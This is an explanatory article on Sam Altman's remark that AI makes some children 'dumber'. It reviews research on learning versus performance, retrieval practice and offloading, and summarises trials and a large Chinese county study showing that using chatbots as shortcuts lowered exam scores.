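# Sam Altman's remark that AI makes some children "dumber", and the evidence on AI and learning

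## What Altman said in New Delhi

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave an interview to The Indian Express in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Responding to the charge that artificial intelligence makes children dumber, he said, "True for some kids." He added that most students are excited by how much more they can do with AI, that teachers once had similar fears about Google, and that schools would need new ways to teach and test. By then, teachers, parents and researchers had been arguing for about three years over whether students who use AI learn less, and Altman's answer touches on most of the points they disagree about.

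Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to the speaker's biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers almost any request a user types, in November 2022. A student can ask it to explain why the French Revolution began, or to write a whole essay on the subject. It can do either in a few seconds, which causes most of the problems schools have with it.

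### The occasion

Altman was in New Delhi during the week of the India AI Impact Summit, which opened on 16 February. He met Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who posted about the meeting on Friday 20 February (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The interview took place the same day at Express Adda, The Indian Express's series of live conversations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) gives this date and places the event on the sidelines of the summit.

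Anant Goenka of The Indian Express asked the questions. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unsigned web summary and so a weak source for anything delicate, reports more than forty of them and describes the format as part interview, part game. Topics included China's lead in manufacturing, data centres in space, and whether Altman and Elon Musk might become friends again. Four days later, the newspaper's audio arm released a recording, Express Audio's *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), with a subtitle advertising 40 questions in 50 minutes. It lasts 50 minutes and 28 seconds, or about 75 seconds per question and answer. On children, Altman had time for only a verdict and a couple of stories, so the passage shouldn't be read as a worked-out position on education.

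### The exchange about children

Business Today reported the exchange in some detail two days after the event, in *'AI can help kids achieve more but overreliance may hurt learning'* (2026). Altman's direct reply to the charge was "True for some kids". He then recalled students who had told him about using AI to get out of schoolwork and, speaking as one of them, said, "This is great. I cheated my way through all of high school." The student also assumed that ChatGPT would do his job for him. "This is very bad," Altman said. Business Today prints the boast and the verdict inside a single pair of quotation marks, but it is clear enough that the verdict is Altman's.

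In the words Business Today quotes, Altman did not say what was bad about it. He may have meant that the student had reached the end of school without learning to think, or that the student had misjudged the job market, since an employer who can get the work from ChatGPT has little reason to pay a person to pass it on. Altman may well have meant both, but only the first is relevant to whether AI makes children dumber.

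Altman then said that most students tell him how excited they are about what they can accomplish with AI, according to Business Today's paraphrase. But he added that "we absolutely have to still teach our kids" to learn, think and be creative, and also to use the tools.

The Google story came from Altman's own schooldays, when teachers feared that a search engine would undermine education by giving every pupil instant access to information. Over the next few years, he said, he watched "teachers come to peace with this" as the education system adapted to the new tool. According to Business Today, schools moved away from memorisation and towards analysis and application, and Altman drew the lesson that a powerful new tool raises what people expect of one another. He predicted that children who grow up with AI will be able to do things that nobody can do today.

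His optimism was conditional. He said schools would have to find "new ways to teach and evaluate" to make sure that "every kid is brought along". He presumably thinks that some children will fall behind if schools carry on as they are, which would be a second admission, less blunt than "True for some kids".

### Whose word was "dumber"?

The word "dumber" was almost certainly Goenka's, or that of the critics whose charge he was relaying. Business Today puts it in quotation marks in its opening sentence, but the word appears in none of the remarks it quotes from Altman. Altman's reply, "True for some kids", also makes sense only as partial agreement with something another person had just said.

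Business Today prints the answer without the question, so it is unclear how much Altman conceded by saying "True". He conceded a good deal if the question was whether AI makes children less able to think, but less if it was a looser question about whether AI is bad for schoolwork. Anyone checking the wording against the audio release will hear an edited version, which seems to be shorter than the video, since the technology site The Decoder quotes lines from as late as 55 minutes and 26 seconds into the video. Either way, Altman accepted the word "dumber" under time pressure and did not choose or define it, so it would be unfair to attribute a theory of intelligence to him because of it.

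The press coverage blurred this. Business Today's opening sentence has Altman "cautioning" that AI could be making some children dumber "if used as a shortcut". That wording suggests he raised the danger himself, but he was answering a question. The condition about shortcuts is a reasonable summary of his anecdote, but Business Today added it; his four-word reply has no "if" in it. The headline goes further. It is in quotation marks and followed by Altman's name, but it includes the word "overreliance", which appears nowhere in the remarks the article quotes. Altman briefly agreed with part of a hostile question and spent the rest of his answer on the other side, but a reader who saw only the headline would think he had come to New Delhi with a balanced warning about education.

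The remark got little coverage outside India. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, covered the same interview for Fortune magazine and led with Altman's observation that training a human also takes a lot of energy. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* covered his forecasts about jobs and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). Even the long summary by Stellar Moments omits the remark about children.

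### What he had said before

Altman had been giving versions of this answer for some time. On a visit to Harvard in May 2024, he argued that universities would do their students a disservice by rejecting AI. "Cheating on homework is obviously bad," he said, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), but he added that what people mean by cheating changes over time. This is milder than "This is very bad", because he was treating the problem as a matter of rules, which can change. Changing the rules would not help the student in the New Delhi story, who has finished school and still expects a chatbot to do his work.

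In July 2025, Altman said on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, This Past Weekend, that "the kids will be fine" and that he was worried about the parents, according to Fortune (2025). He told the Google story there too, setting it in his junior high school, and said that his own child would "probably not" go to college. He did worry about the effect of short video on children, but at the time only other companies offered it.

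Altman did not necessarily change his mind between July and February. "The kids will be fine" is a forecast about a generation, and a generation can do well while a fair number of its members do badly. It is also partly a comparison with older people, who have to adjust to AI in the middle of their lives. But the two statements differ in emphasis, and a parent who heard only the podcast would have had no hint that Altman thought ChatGPT was harming any students. The Next Web's *Sam Altman's underrated AI fear* reports that he has also named "cognitive atrophy", the weakening of mental abilities that people stop using, as a danger that gets too little attention. He continued the podcast's theme in September 2026, when he drew a backlash by saying that children growing up today will never be smarter than AI, as International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman's 'Ai Smarter Than Kids' Claim Sparks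 Backlash* (2026) reported.

### OpenAI's interest in the answer

OpenAI makes money when people use ChatGPT. In an article published just before the summit, Altman wrote that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, second only to the United States, and more student users than any other country. The figures are OpenAI's own and appeared in The Morung Express' *India has all ingredients to lead in AI* (2026). Goenka's question about children therefore concerned a large group of OpenAI's customers in India.

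Raghav Gupta, OpenAI's head of education for India and the Asia-Pacific region, has been franker than Altman. Students are using ChatGPT "as a shortcut tool, as a cheating tool, and it will compromise their learning", he said at an event in India, describing a worry he considers valid. The Free Press Journal reports that he wanted students to use the technology correctly, not avoid it. In an interview for The Straits Times' *AI a personal tutor, not shortcut to a grade* (2026), he said that learning takes friction. The same interview describes a "capability overhang", the company's term for the average user drawing on only a fraction of what its models can do. On that view, a good part of the problem is that people use AI too little, or too unimaginatively.

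Altman and Gupta both blame how some students use the product, and both describe a remedy in which those students keep using it. Altman also leaves the hardest work to schools. In the remarks that Business Today quotes, he asks teachers to change how they teach and examine students, but he proposes no change to ChatGPT.

Altman sells chatbots, but he may still be right that they help most students. He would have had reason to say so whether or not it was true, so the reassuring parts of his answer are weak evidence by themselves. His concession that AI makes "some kids" dumber should count for somewhat more, because it went against his commercial interest. It did him little harm, though, since by February 2026 a flat denial would have sounded absurd to any teacher in the audience, and "some kids" was about the smallest concession the question allowed.

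### Five claims in one answer

The answer is short, but it runs together several claims that call for quite different evidence:

1. Shortcut use harms some children. Shortcut use here means having AI do the part of a task that the student needed to do in order to learn.
2. The children it harms are a minority.
3. AI helps the rest to learn more and do more.
4. The worry about AI resembles the early worry about Google, which passed.
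5. Schools can adapt to AI, and they must.

A person could accept some of these claims and reject others. If shortcut use does real damage and most students use AI that way, Altman would be right about the harm but wrong that only a minority do it. Schools might need to change even if the comparison with Google is poor. They would then need to change more urgently, because they could not count on the worry fading by itself as it did with Google.

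Altman's evidence was anecdotal. His example of harm was the boastful student, and the story is probably inexact, because ChatGPT was only a little over three years old in February 2026 and nobody could yet have used it to cheat through four full years of an American high school. He based his view of the happy majority on his impression of what students tell him. But students who get to talk to the head of OpenAI are not a random sample of schoolchildren, and a student who has stopped learning may not realize it or say so. The Google comparison rested on one pupil's memory of his teachers.

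The evidence about excitement has a further weakness. In Altman's own story, the student who cheated his way through high school was delighted, and the first words Altman gave him were "This is great." If a student who learned next to nothing can be as pleased with ChatGPT as one who learned a lot, counting pleased students cannot show how many are learning.

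## What "dumber" can mean: finished work, learning and ability

The claim that AI makes some children "dumber" could mean that they hand in worse schoolwork, that they learn less, or that they become less intelligent. AI can improve one of these while worsening another, since a child can hand in better essays while learning less from each one.

### Better work and less learning

AI mostly improves assisted performance, meaning the quality of a student's work while AI is available. Learning is a lasting gain in what a student knows or can do, and it shows later, without AI. Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as the temporary changes in knowledge or behaviour that a teacher can observe during or just after practice. It reviews decades of experiments in which performance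 improved and learning did not, or the reverse. Cramming is an everyday example, since a student can do well on a test and remember little of the material by the end of term.

Research on AI often fails to separate performance from learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) criticises a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Deng and colleagues, who set out to measure ChatGPT's effect on "student learning" but reported a large gain in "academic performance". According to *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on the same problem, 51 studies contributed to that estimate. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they did, and only nine clearly prohibited it. A student who uses ChatGPT during a test will probably score well, but part of the score will come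 from ChatGPT's work.

### Would less learning mean less intelligence?

A claim about intelligence goes further. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separate skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). People acquire skills through practice, so they think handing the practice to AI will almost certainly hold skills back. It may also wear down skills people already have. They cite a study in which doctors found growths called adenomas in about 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before an AI detection tool was introduced. After its introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool.

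Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities to hold up better, mainly because brain-training exercises make people better at the exercises and little else, which suggests that these abilities are hard to change. This argument is suggestive at best, because an ability that is hard to improve through training could still weaken through years of disuse. They also note that schooling is an exception and does seem to change basic abilities modestly. A child who let a chatbot do most of their schoolwork might therefore miss part of that gain, though this is speculation. Cash and colleagues list the effects of prolonged offloading, and of offloading in childhood, as open questions.

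To show that AI lowers intelligence, researchers would have to test reasoning and memory with problems that no lesson had covered, follow the same children for years, and compare them with similar children who used AI less. Most studies of AI use measure finished work or scores on the material taught. A lower algebra mark shows that a child knows less algebra, which doesn't mean the child is less intelligent. The nearest thing to evidence about general ability is a survey by Michael Gerlich, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* Frequent users of AI did worse on measures of critical thinking, especially if they were young. But people who already think less critically may also be more likely to rely on AI. Altman's claim is much easier to defend if "dumber" means that some children learn less than they would without AI.

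### How a finished answer gets in the way

Suppose a girl has ten problems to solve at home after a lesson on simultaneous equations. She has to recall the method and try it. She gets a sign wrong, sees that her numbers don't fit the second equation, and goes back to find the mistake. By the tenth problem, she recalls the method more quickly. If a chatbot gives her ten finished solutions, her homework will probably be better, but she will at most have read them, without recalling the method, trying it or correcting a mistake.

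Reading a text is a poor substitute for recalling it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had 180 undergraduates learn a short passage about the sun or sea otters over four periods. One group read the passage in all four. A second group read it in three periods, then spent the fourth writing down what they could remember. A third group read it in one period and spent the other three writing down what they could remember. Nobody told the students what they had missed. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half a week later.

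| What the students did | Average number of readings | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Students who reread the passage remembered more after five minutes. After a week, though, those who had read it about three times and practised recalling it remembered about 50% more than those who had read it about fourteen times. Psychologists call this kind of recall retrieval practice, and its benefit the testing effect. *Learning psychological research and statistical concepts using retrieval-based practice* reports the same reversal with drier material. After a week, students who had practised recalling the material remembered about 38% of it, compared with 24% for those who had reread it.

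The participants were adults remembering short texts, and the comparison was with rereading, not with using a chatbot. Applying the result to a child who copies out a solution is an inference, but it seems a safe one, because copying usually demands less thought than rereading.

Producing an answer also helps, even when it comes from general knowledge rather than from memory of a lesson. This is the generation effect, which psychologists usually credit to experiments that Slamecka and Graf published in 1978. In a typical version described by Soderstrom and Bjork, people either read a pair of opposites such as "long–short" or see "hot–???" and supply "cold" themselves. They later remember the words they supplied better than the ones they read. Wrong guesses can help too. Almost nobody who sees "whale–???" guesses the intended partner, "mammal", yet people who guess before seeing it remember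 the pair better than people who only study it.

The closest earlier parallel to AI help may be a 1968 experiment, also in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, in which people learned to track a target with a joystick. Those who had another person guide their hands did better during training. Six weeks later they did worse than those who had practised alone, and no better than people who had only watched.

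Robert Bjork calls obstacles that slow a student down but make learning last "desirable difficulties". One example is mixing different types of problem during practice. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) cites a study in which students learned to calculate the volumes of various solids. A week later, those who had practised the types mixed together solved 63% of new problems, against 20% for those who had practised one type at a time. But Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty isn't desirable if the student lacks the knowledge to overcome it.

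### Offloading, shortcuts, overreliance and cheating

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Examples include writing a shopping list, using a calculator and, as Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) points out, counting on your fingers. It is often sensible. Reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, and few people need to practise remembering appointments.

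Shortcut use is narrower, covering only the part of a task that the student was meant to learn from. Overreliance is shortcut use so regular that the student fails to build, or loses, the ability to work without AI. Cheating is using help that the school forbids, whether or not the student learns.

A boy who has mastered simultaneous equations and secretly lets a chatbot do the last five problems has cheated, but he has missed little learning. If a teacher allows the class to use AI summaries of a novel, students who read them aren't cheating, but they may be skipping the reading that the lesson was for. A student who takes one shortcut on a busy night is not overreliant on AI. Schools that treat all of this as cheating will tend to look for rule-breakers and miss the permitted uses that harm learning.

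Shortcuts can become habits, though. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had AI give them one answer did so again on the next question about 70% of the time. Prompts to reflect on their own thinking reduced this to 56%. Some of the repetition may come from people who found all the questions hard. But in randomised trials, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that about ten minutes of AI help made people more likely to give up once they lost it. This could be how overreliance starts, though it is still far from overreliance itself. Medina, in *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI*, describes what may be a later stage. When she asked her 11th-grade English class in New York City about irony in Kate Chopin, one student replied, "I use ChatGPT. How am I supposed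 to know that?"

### Some hard cases

One way to tell whether a student is taking a shortcut is to ask whether the student is doing the part of the work that the lesson is meant to teach.

A student who attempts a problem, gets stuck and then asks AI for an explanation has already recalled and tried what they could, so asking is usually not a shortcut. The explanation supplies the correction, and the experiments on wrong guesses suggest that the failed attempt may even help. The student does need to make a real attempt first, which takes more than ten seconds of looking at the page. It would also be wise to solve the next problem alone.

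A student who rewrites an essay drafted by AI is a harder case. The rewriting is the exercise in a lesson on editing, but in a lesson on building an argument, AI has already chosen and ordered the claims, so even a thorough rewrite may not give the student that practice. Cash and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that people can improve by using AI's output as an example to imitate. A student could get that benefit by writing a draft first and then comparing it with AI's.

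A child who uses AI to fix spelling in a lesson about argument is offloading work without taking a shortcut, but doing the same in spelling practice would be a shortcut. This distinction is harder to apply to young children, who are still learning to spell in every lesson, even when the lesson is about something else.

A student with dyslexia may put so much effort into reading a page of a history textbook that little is left for the history. Bjork (2016) writes in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that a difficulty becomes undesirable if the learner lacks the knowledge and cues to succeed at it. AI can remove this obstacle by reading the page aloud, so the student can think about the causes of the war. If AI also listed the causes, the student would miss out on that thinking, as any other student would. In a reading lesson, the student still needs to practice reading, at a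 level where they can succeed.

### When offloading frees effort for learning

People can hold only a little in mind at once, so removing one demand can leave more room for another. That is the best reason to let the student in the argument lesson use a spellchecker, but it helps only if the student applies the freed effort to something useful.

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) tested how offloading affects memory, using a copying task on a tablet. Participants rebuilt an arrangement of 12 pictures but could not see the original and their copy at the same time. They could offload by looking back often and remembering only a picture or two each time. When the researchers added a two-second wait before each look, participants looked back less and copied less efficiently, but they did better on a surprise memory test. Telling people about the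 test in advance did not remove the memory loss from offloading when they could choose how much to offload. But in a final experiment, the researchers forced some people to offload as much as possible, and those who knew a test was coming made up almost all of the loss.

So students can offload work and still learn if they put the spare effort into the material, but they often don't. Yan and colleagues describe a study in which students who researched a scientific issue with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than those who used a search engine, but reasoned less well about it. Beginners also have less to do with the time they save. A mathematician who offloads a routine calculation can think about the proof, but a twelve-year-old may have no harder problem to move on to. An, Baumer and colleagues argue in *Generative AI hasn't changed learning* that AI's answers help experts more than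 novices, who still need to build up the knowledge that experts have.

### Why students misjudge their own learning

Students may not notice that a shortcut is harming their learning, because a clear answer can make them feel they understand, while effort can make them feel they are failing. Bjork and Bjork explain that reading a chapter a second time makes it familiar, and students mistake that familiarity for comprehension. A well-written chatbot answer is likely to have the same effect, because following each step is much easier than producing it.

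Roediger and Karpicke asked students to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they would remember the passage a week later. Those who had only reread it gave the highest average prediction, 4.8, but remembered the least. Those who had practised recalling it three times remembered the most but gave an average of 4.0, presumably because trying to recall it had shown them what they didn't know.

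AI seems to cause similar mistakes. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people who used AI scored higher on logic problems but overestimated how well they had done. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a classroom trial in Turkey that also found a marked gap between what students thought they had learned and what they could do. The happy students Altman described may also have overestimated how much they had learned.

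### What a good test of harm looks like

A convincing study of harm needs a supervised exam taken without AI. The exam should come some time after the lesson, because Roediger and Karpicke found that rereading led to better scores after five minutes but not on later tests. It also helps if some questions differ from the ones students practised, so that they have to apply what they know. The study also needs a comparison group, because a fall in marks after ChatGPT arrived could also come from a harder exam or the lasting effects of pandemic school closures.

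The best way to form that group is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign students to use AI or not. If there are enough students, the two groups will be about equally able, hard-working and well taught, so a later difference is probably due to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly gave some undergraduates access to AI while they learned a new topic, then tested everyone immediately and a week later. Those with access did better both times, so access to AI does not always reduce learning. Most trials are short and artificial, though, and a student who uses AI for an hour in front of researchers may use it quite differently at home during the school year.

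Where researchers can't assign students to use AI at random, they can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopts AI with the change in a group that doesn't. Suppose the adopters' average exam mark falls from 60 to 58 while the others' rises from 60 to 63. The estimated effect is a loss of 5 marks, the 2 that the adopters lost plus the 3 that the others gained. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If students took up AI because they were already losing interest in school, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of that lost interest. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the two groups had similar trends before the adopters started using AI. The method suits cases where students take up AI at different times, as they did in a large Chinese study of homework.

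Correlations are weaker evidence. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 university students and found that those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework. AI may have made them less reflective, or less reflective students may have been more inclined to trust and use AI. One result in *Designing Against Deskilling* has the same problem. For each increase of 10 percentage points in how often participants took answers from AI, their odds of getting a later question right without it were 32% lower. For someone with a 50% chance of getting it right, that would mean a drop to about 40%. But the participants chose how many answers to take, and those who were struggling probably took more.

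Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out scores are, so that they can compare results from different tests. If an exam has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of students usually score between 50 and 70. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, or two and a half marks on this exam, which would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* reports that retrieval practice typically adds 0.50 to 0.63 standard deviations, or five to six marks. The meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues put the benefit of ChatGPT at about 0.7, or seven marks, but students earned some of those marks with ChatGPT's help.

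## Evidence that shortcut use reduces learning

The clearest evidence that AI can reduce learning comes from a randomised trial in Turkish high schools. The trial covered only short practice sessions, and a student who uses AI at home for two years may fare better or worse. In mid-2026, researchers released two much larger studies of ordinary use. One followed nearly 27,000 students in a Chinese county, and the other used ten years of records from an American maths platform.

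### The Turkish trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in 2023 with nearly 1,000 high-school students, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The students practised maths problems, then took an exam without AI in the same 90-minute session. One group practised with a general-purpose chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Another used an AI tutor based on the same model. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the tutor included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer. The remaining students practised without AI, using ordinary resources such as a textbook.

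| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the average of the students without AI. If those students averaged 50 marks in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 41.5.

PsyPost reports that most students in the chatbot group just asked for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes onto their practice sheets. But the researchers chose which students got the chatbot, not how they used it, so the 17% is an average that includes students who used it sensibly. Those who copied everything probably lost more.

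The AI tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had used a textbook instead. Holding back answers seems to have prevented the harm without adding a lasting benefit. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both products were helping.

The chatbot group's result is more worrying because the exam came straight after practice. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who only reread did well at first, but the Turkish students who used the chatbot were already behind at the end of the lesson. A later exam might have shown a larger gap, or it might have shown that the students soon caught up.

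### Trials since then

Later trials have had mixed results. In experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people scored higher in maths and reading while they had AI, but did worse than others once they lost access to it. This matches the pattern in the Turkish study, but in people outside a classroom.

A trial by Barcaui tested memory after a longer gap. Business undergraduates at a Brazilian university studied a topic, and those who could use ChatGPT freely scored 11 percentage points (0.68 standard deviations) lower on a test about six weeks later. This account comes from a blog post, *The word permanent isn't in the paper* (2026), which rebuts a social media claim that the damage from AI doesn't reverse. The two studies behind that claim followed people for only 30 and 45 days, so they could not show whether any loss was permanent.

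In Contractor and Reyes's trial, by contrast, undergraduates learned more with AI and were still ahead a week later. The task may explain the difference. In the Turkish trial, the quickest way to use the chatbot let students skip the practice itself. Contractor and Reyes's students had to understand a new concept and write about it, and those with AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. How they used AI also seemed to matter. Students who asked it to explain concepts wrote better essays a week later without it, while those who had it generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. But students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

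So access to AI can help or harm learning, and it is important to know how students use it when no researcher is present.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses 30 months of records on 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The county has more than a million people and an annual output of just under $6,000 per person. Almost none of the students used AI when the records began in September 2022. By June 2025, about 80% did, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

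Students started at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences, comparing those who started in each month with students who never used AI.

The exam scores came from monthly closed-book tests in seven to nine subjects. Students opened and submitted their homework on a digital platform, which gave the researchers weekly marks and a rough measure of the time spent. After about six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but exam scores were 20% lower.

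The loss was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off. The Turkish students, by contrast, lost 17% within a single lesson. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that copying was easier in Turkey because the researchers there had loaded the problems into the chatbot in advance. The Chinese students had to work out for themselves how to get a general-purpose chatbot to do their homework.

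The comparison also suggests that the main problem in Turkey was that students missed the practice. The chatbot there was wrong half the time, so it may also have taught them bad methods. If that were the main problem, today's far more accurate models would do less damage. But the Chinese chatbots were already good at schoolwork, and exam scores still fell by about as much as in Turkey. In tests by other researchers, two of the Chinese chatbots answered around 90% of ordinary school questions correctly.

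### The entrance exams

In China, the Zhongkao exam at the end of grade 9 determines which high school students attend, and the Gaokao at the end of grade 12 determines which university. Researchers estimated that students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao than they would have without it.

The average loss among AI users was about 7% on each exam, and students who didn't use AI had no such loss. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, makes the damage look about three times as large by writing that "overall student performance" had fallen by the amounts given above by the end of June 2025.

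The average was lower because entrance exams cover several years of lessons. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had already learned most of that material without it, but monthly exams that spring mostly tested what the class had covered since January.

The two-year estimates are also less certain than the monthly ones. Each student takes an entrance exam only once, so the researchers could not check whether AI users' scores on it were already falling before they started using AI. They used each student's last monthly exam before AI use as the starting point instead. A regression that controlled for earlier scores and family background gave similar results. But AI use in the county stayed low throughout 2023, so few students could have used it for two years by June 2025. Those who had were unusually early adopters, and they started with much weaker chatbots than students have now.

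### Which students and subjects lost most

The losses in monthly exams varied a good deal. These estimates are for six to ten months after students started using AI:

| Group or subject | Fall in exam scores |
|---|---|
| Used AI for up to 1 hour a week | 5% |
| Used AI for 5 hours a week or more | 30% |
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and maths | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Top third of students before AI | 24% |
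| Bottom third of students before AI | 16% |
| Lower secondary | 24% |
| Upper secondary | 17% |

The sixfold difference between light and heavy users is what one would expect if AI caused the losses, but it isn't proof, since students who rely on a chatbot for five hours a week may also be less interested in school. Boys lost slightly more than girls (21.6% against 18.4%), and differences in reported hours of use account for most of that gap.

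More surprisingly, politics and geography suffered most in this county, whereas most trials have tested AI in maths, programming or foreign languages. Chinese may have held up because students read and speak it all day, however they do their homework, though this is a guess. Ranked by size of loss, the subjects came in almost the same order in the entrance exams, which different people set and marked. Any cause other than AI would have had to produce the same pattern in both kinds of exam.

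The best students lost the most, partly because the researchers expressed every loss as a percentage of the overall average score, and strong students had more marks to lose. But the gap is too wide for that to be the only reason. Strong students had probably been learning more from their homework, so they lost more when they stopped doing it.

### The students who kept doing their homework

Students who did not use AI rarely finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, so Strömberg and colleagues counted AI users who did as outsourcing their homework. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met that definition. Half took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. The fast finishers got about the same homework marks as a chatbot would by itself, and they did very badly in exams.

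AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. They also got better homework marks, so they were probably using AI for at least some of the work. Their exam scores before AI had been close to average, so the result doesn't seem to come from an unusually able group. The losses therefore fell mainly on the students who rushed. (The 81% is their share of AI users, not their share of the lost marks, which the researchers do not calculate.)

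The Economist, which brought the study to wide attention, concluded that AI can make learning more productive for those who use it intelligently. Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued that students with AI do as well as others, or better, once you control for how long they study. Riley replied in *The 50 Percent Problem*, an earlier version of his essay, that controlling for study time erases the main finding. He also asked Strömberg about the AI users who spent at least 75 minutes on homework and seemed to do especially well. Only 20 students were in that group, each for a single month.

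Riley has the stronger argument. AI appears to do most of its harm by cutting study time, so a comparison of students who studied equally long leaves out most of the harm. The comparison is still useful to a parent, because it suggests that an hour of real work with AI available is not wasted. But it gives little support to the idea that AI makes the hour more productive, since the careful users did about as well in exams as students without AI.

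Riley's headline figure in the earlier version of his essay was that about half of all students had fully outsourced their homework. The researchers' figure was half of AI users who had used it for more than five months, and the later version corrects this. Among all AI users, including recent starters, it was 34%.

A student who copies also might not recover by spending another 20 minutes on the work. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the careful users may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with AI. A student who only knows how to get answers from a chatbot might use the extra time to get more answers.

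### Why the county average fell by only 10%

Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9% in June 2025. A quick calculation seems to contradict this. If 80% of students use AI and each loses 20%, the average should fall by 0.8 × 20%, or 16%.

The difference comes from students who had only recently started using AI. AI use jumped in September 2024 and again in January 2025, around the time of two releases by DeepSeek. Many users had therefore been using AI for only a few months, and the full loss takes about six months to appear. Dividing 9.9% by 0.8, the share of students using AI, gives an average loss of about 12% per user, compared with 20% for those who had used it longer. The researchers calculated the 9.9% by multiplying their estimate of the average loss among users by the share of students using AI, rather than observing a drop in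 the county average, so the figure can't serve as an independent check on the rest of the study.

The county average may never fall by the full 16%, because the loss per user has been shrinking. Students who had used AI for exactly five months were about 25% down in early 2023, but only 16% down in June 2025. If 80% of students each lost 16%, the average would fall by about 13%. The same improvement appears among just the students who started in October 2022, so it does not come from a change in who uses AI. Students or teachers may be learning to cope. Riley is less hopeful, because the share of students using AI has probably risen since 2025, and companies now market agents to students that can complete whole assignments for them.

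Schools could easily have missed the problem at first. By the same method, AI lowered the county average by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. A teacher who sees one subject would not have been alarmed by a pupil's marks either, because falls of that size in a single subject appeared in about 4% of the monthly records of students without AI.

### Objections to the Chinese study

*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) summarises a podcast discussion of the study's weaknesses. Students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper contains little about the quality of the exams.

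The method depends on students' own reports of when they started using AI. In June 2025, teachers sent out a survey and told students to look up the registration dates in their AI apps, but the researchers can't tell how many did. If students had reported starting later than they really did, their scores would have begun to fall before the reported month, but the scores show no such early drop. If they had reported starting too early, perhaps because they registered long before they used the app much, the loss would look more gradual than it was but end up the same size. Some students may have hidden their AI use, which would have put AI users in the comparison group and made the loss look too small.

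The exams are less of a concern. Teachers wrote the monthly tests and may have changed them as AI spread, but students in grades 9 and 12 also took county-wide exams with the same questions in every school, and AI users' scores on those fell by about 23%. Provincial experts write the entrance exams while living in a sealed facility, and two graders mark each written answer without knowing whose it is.

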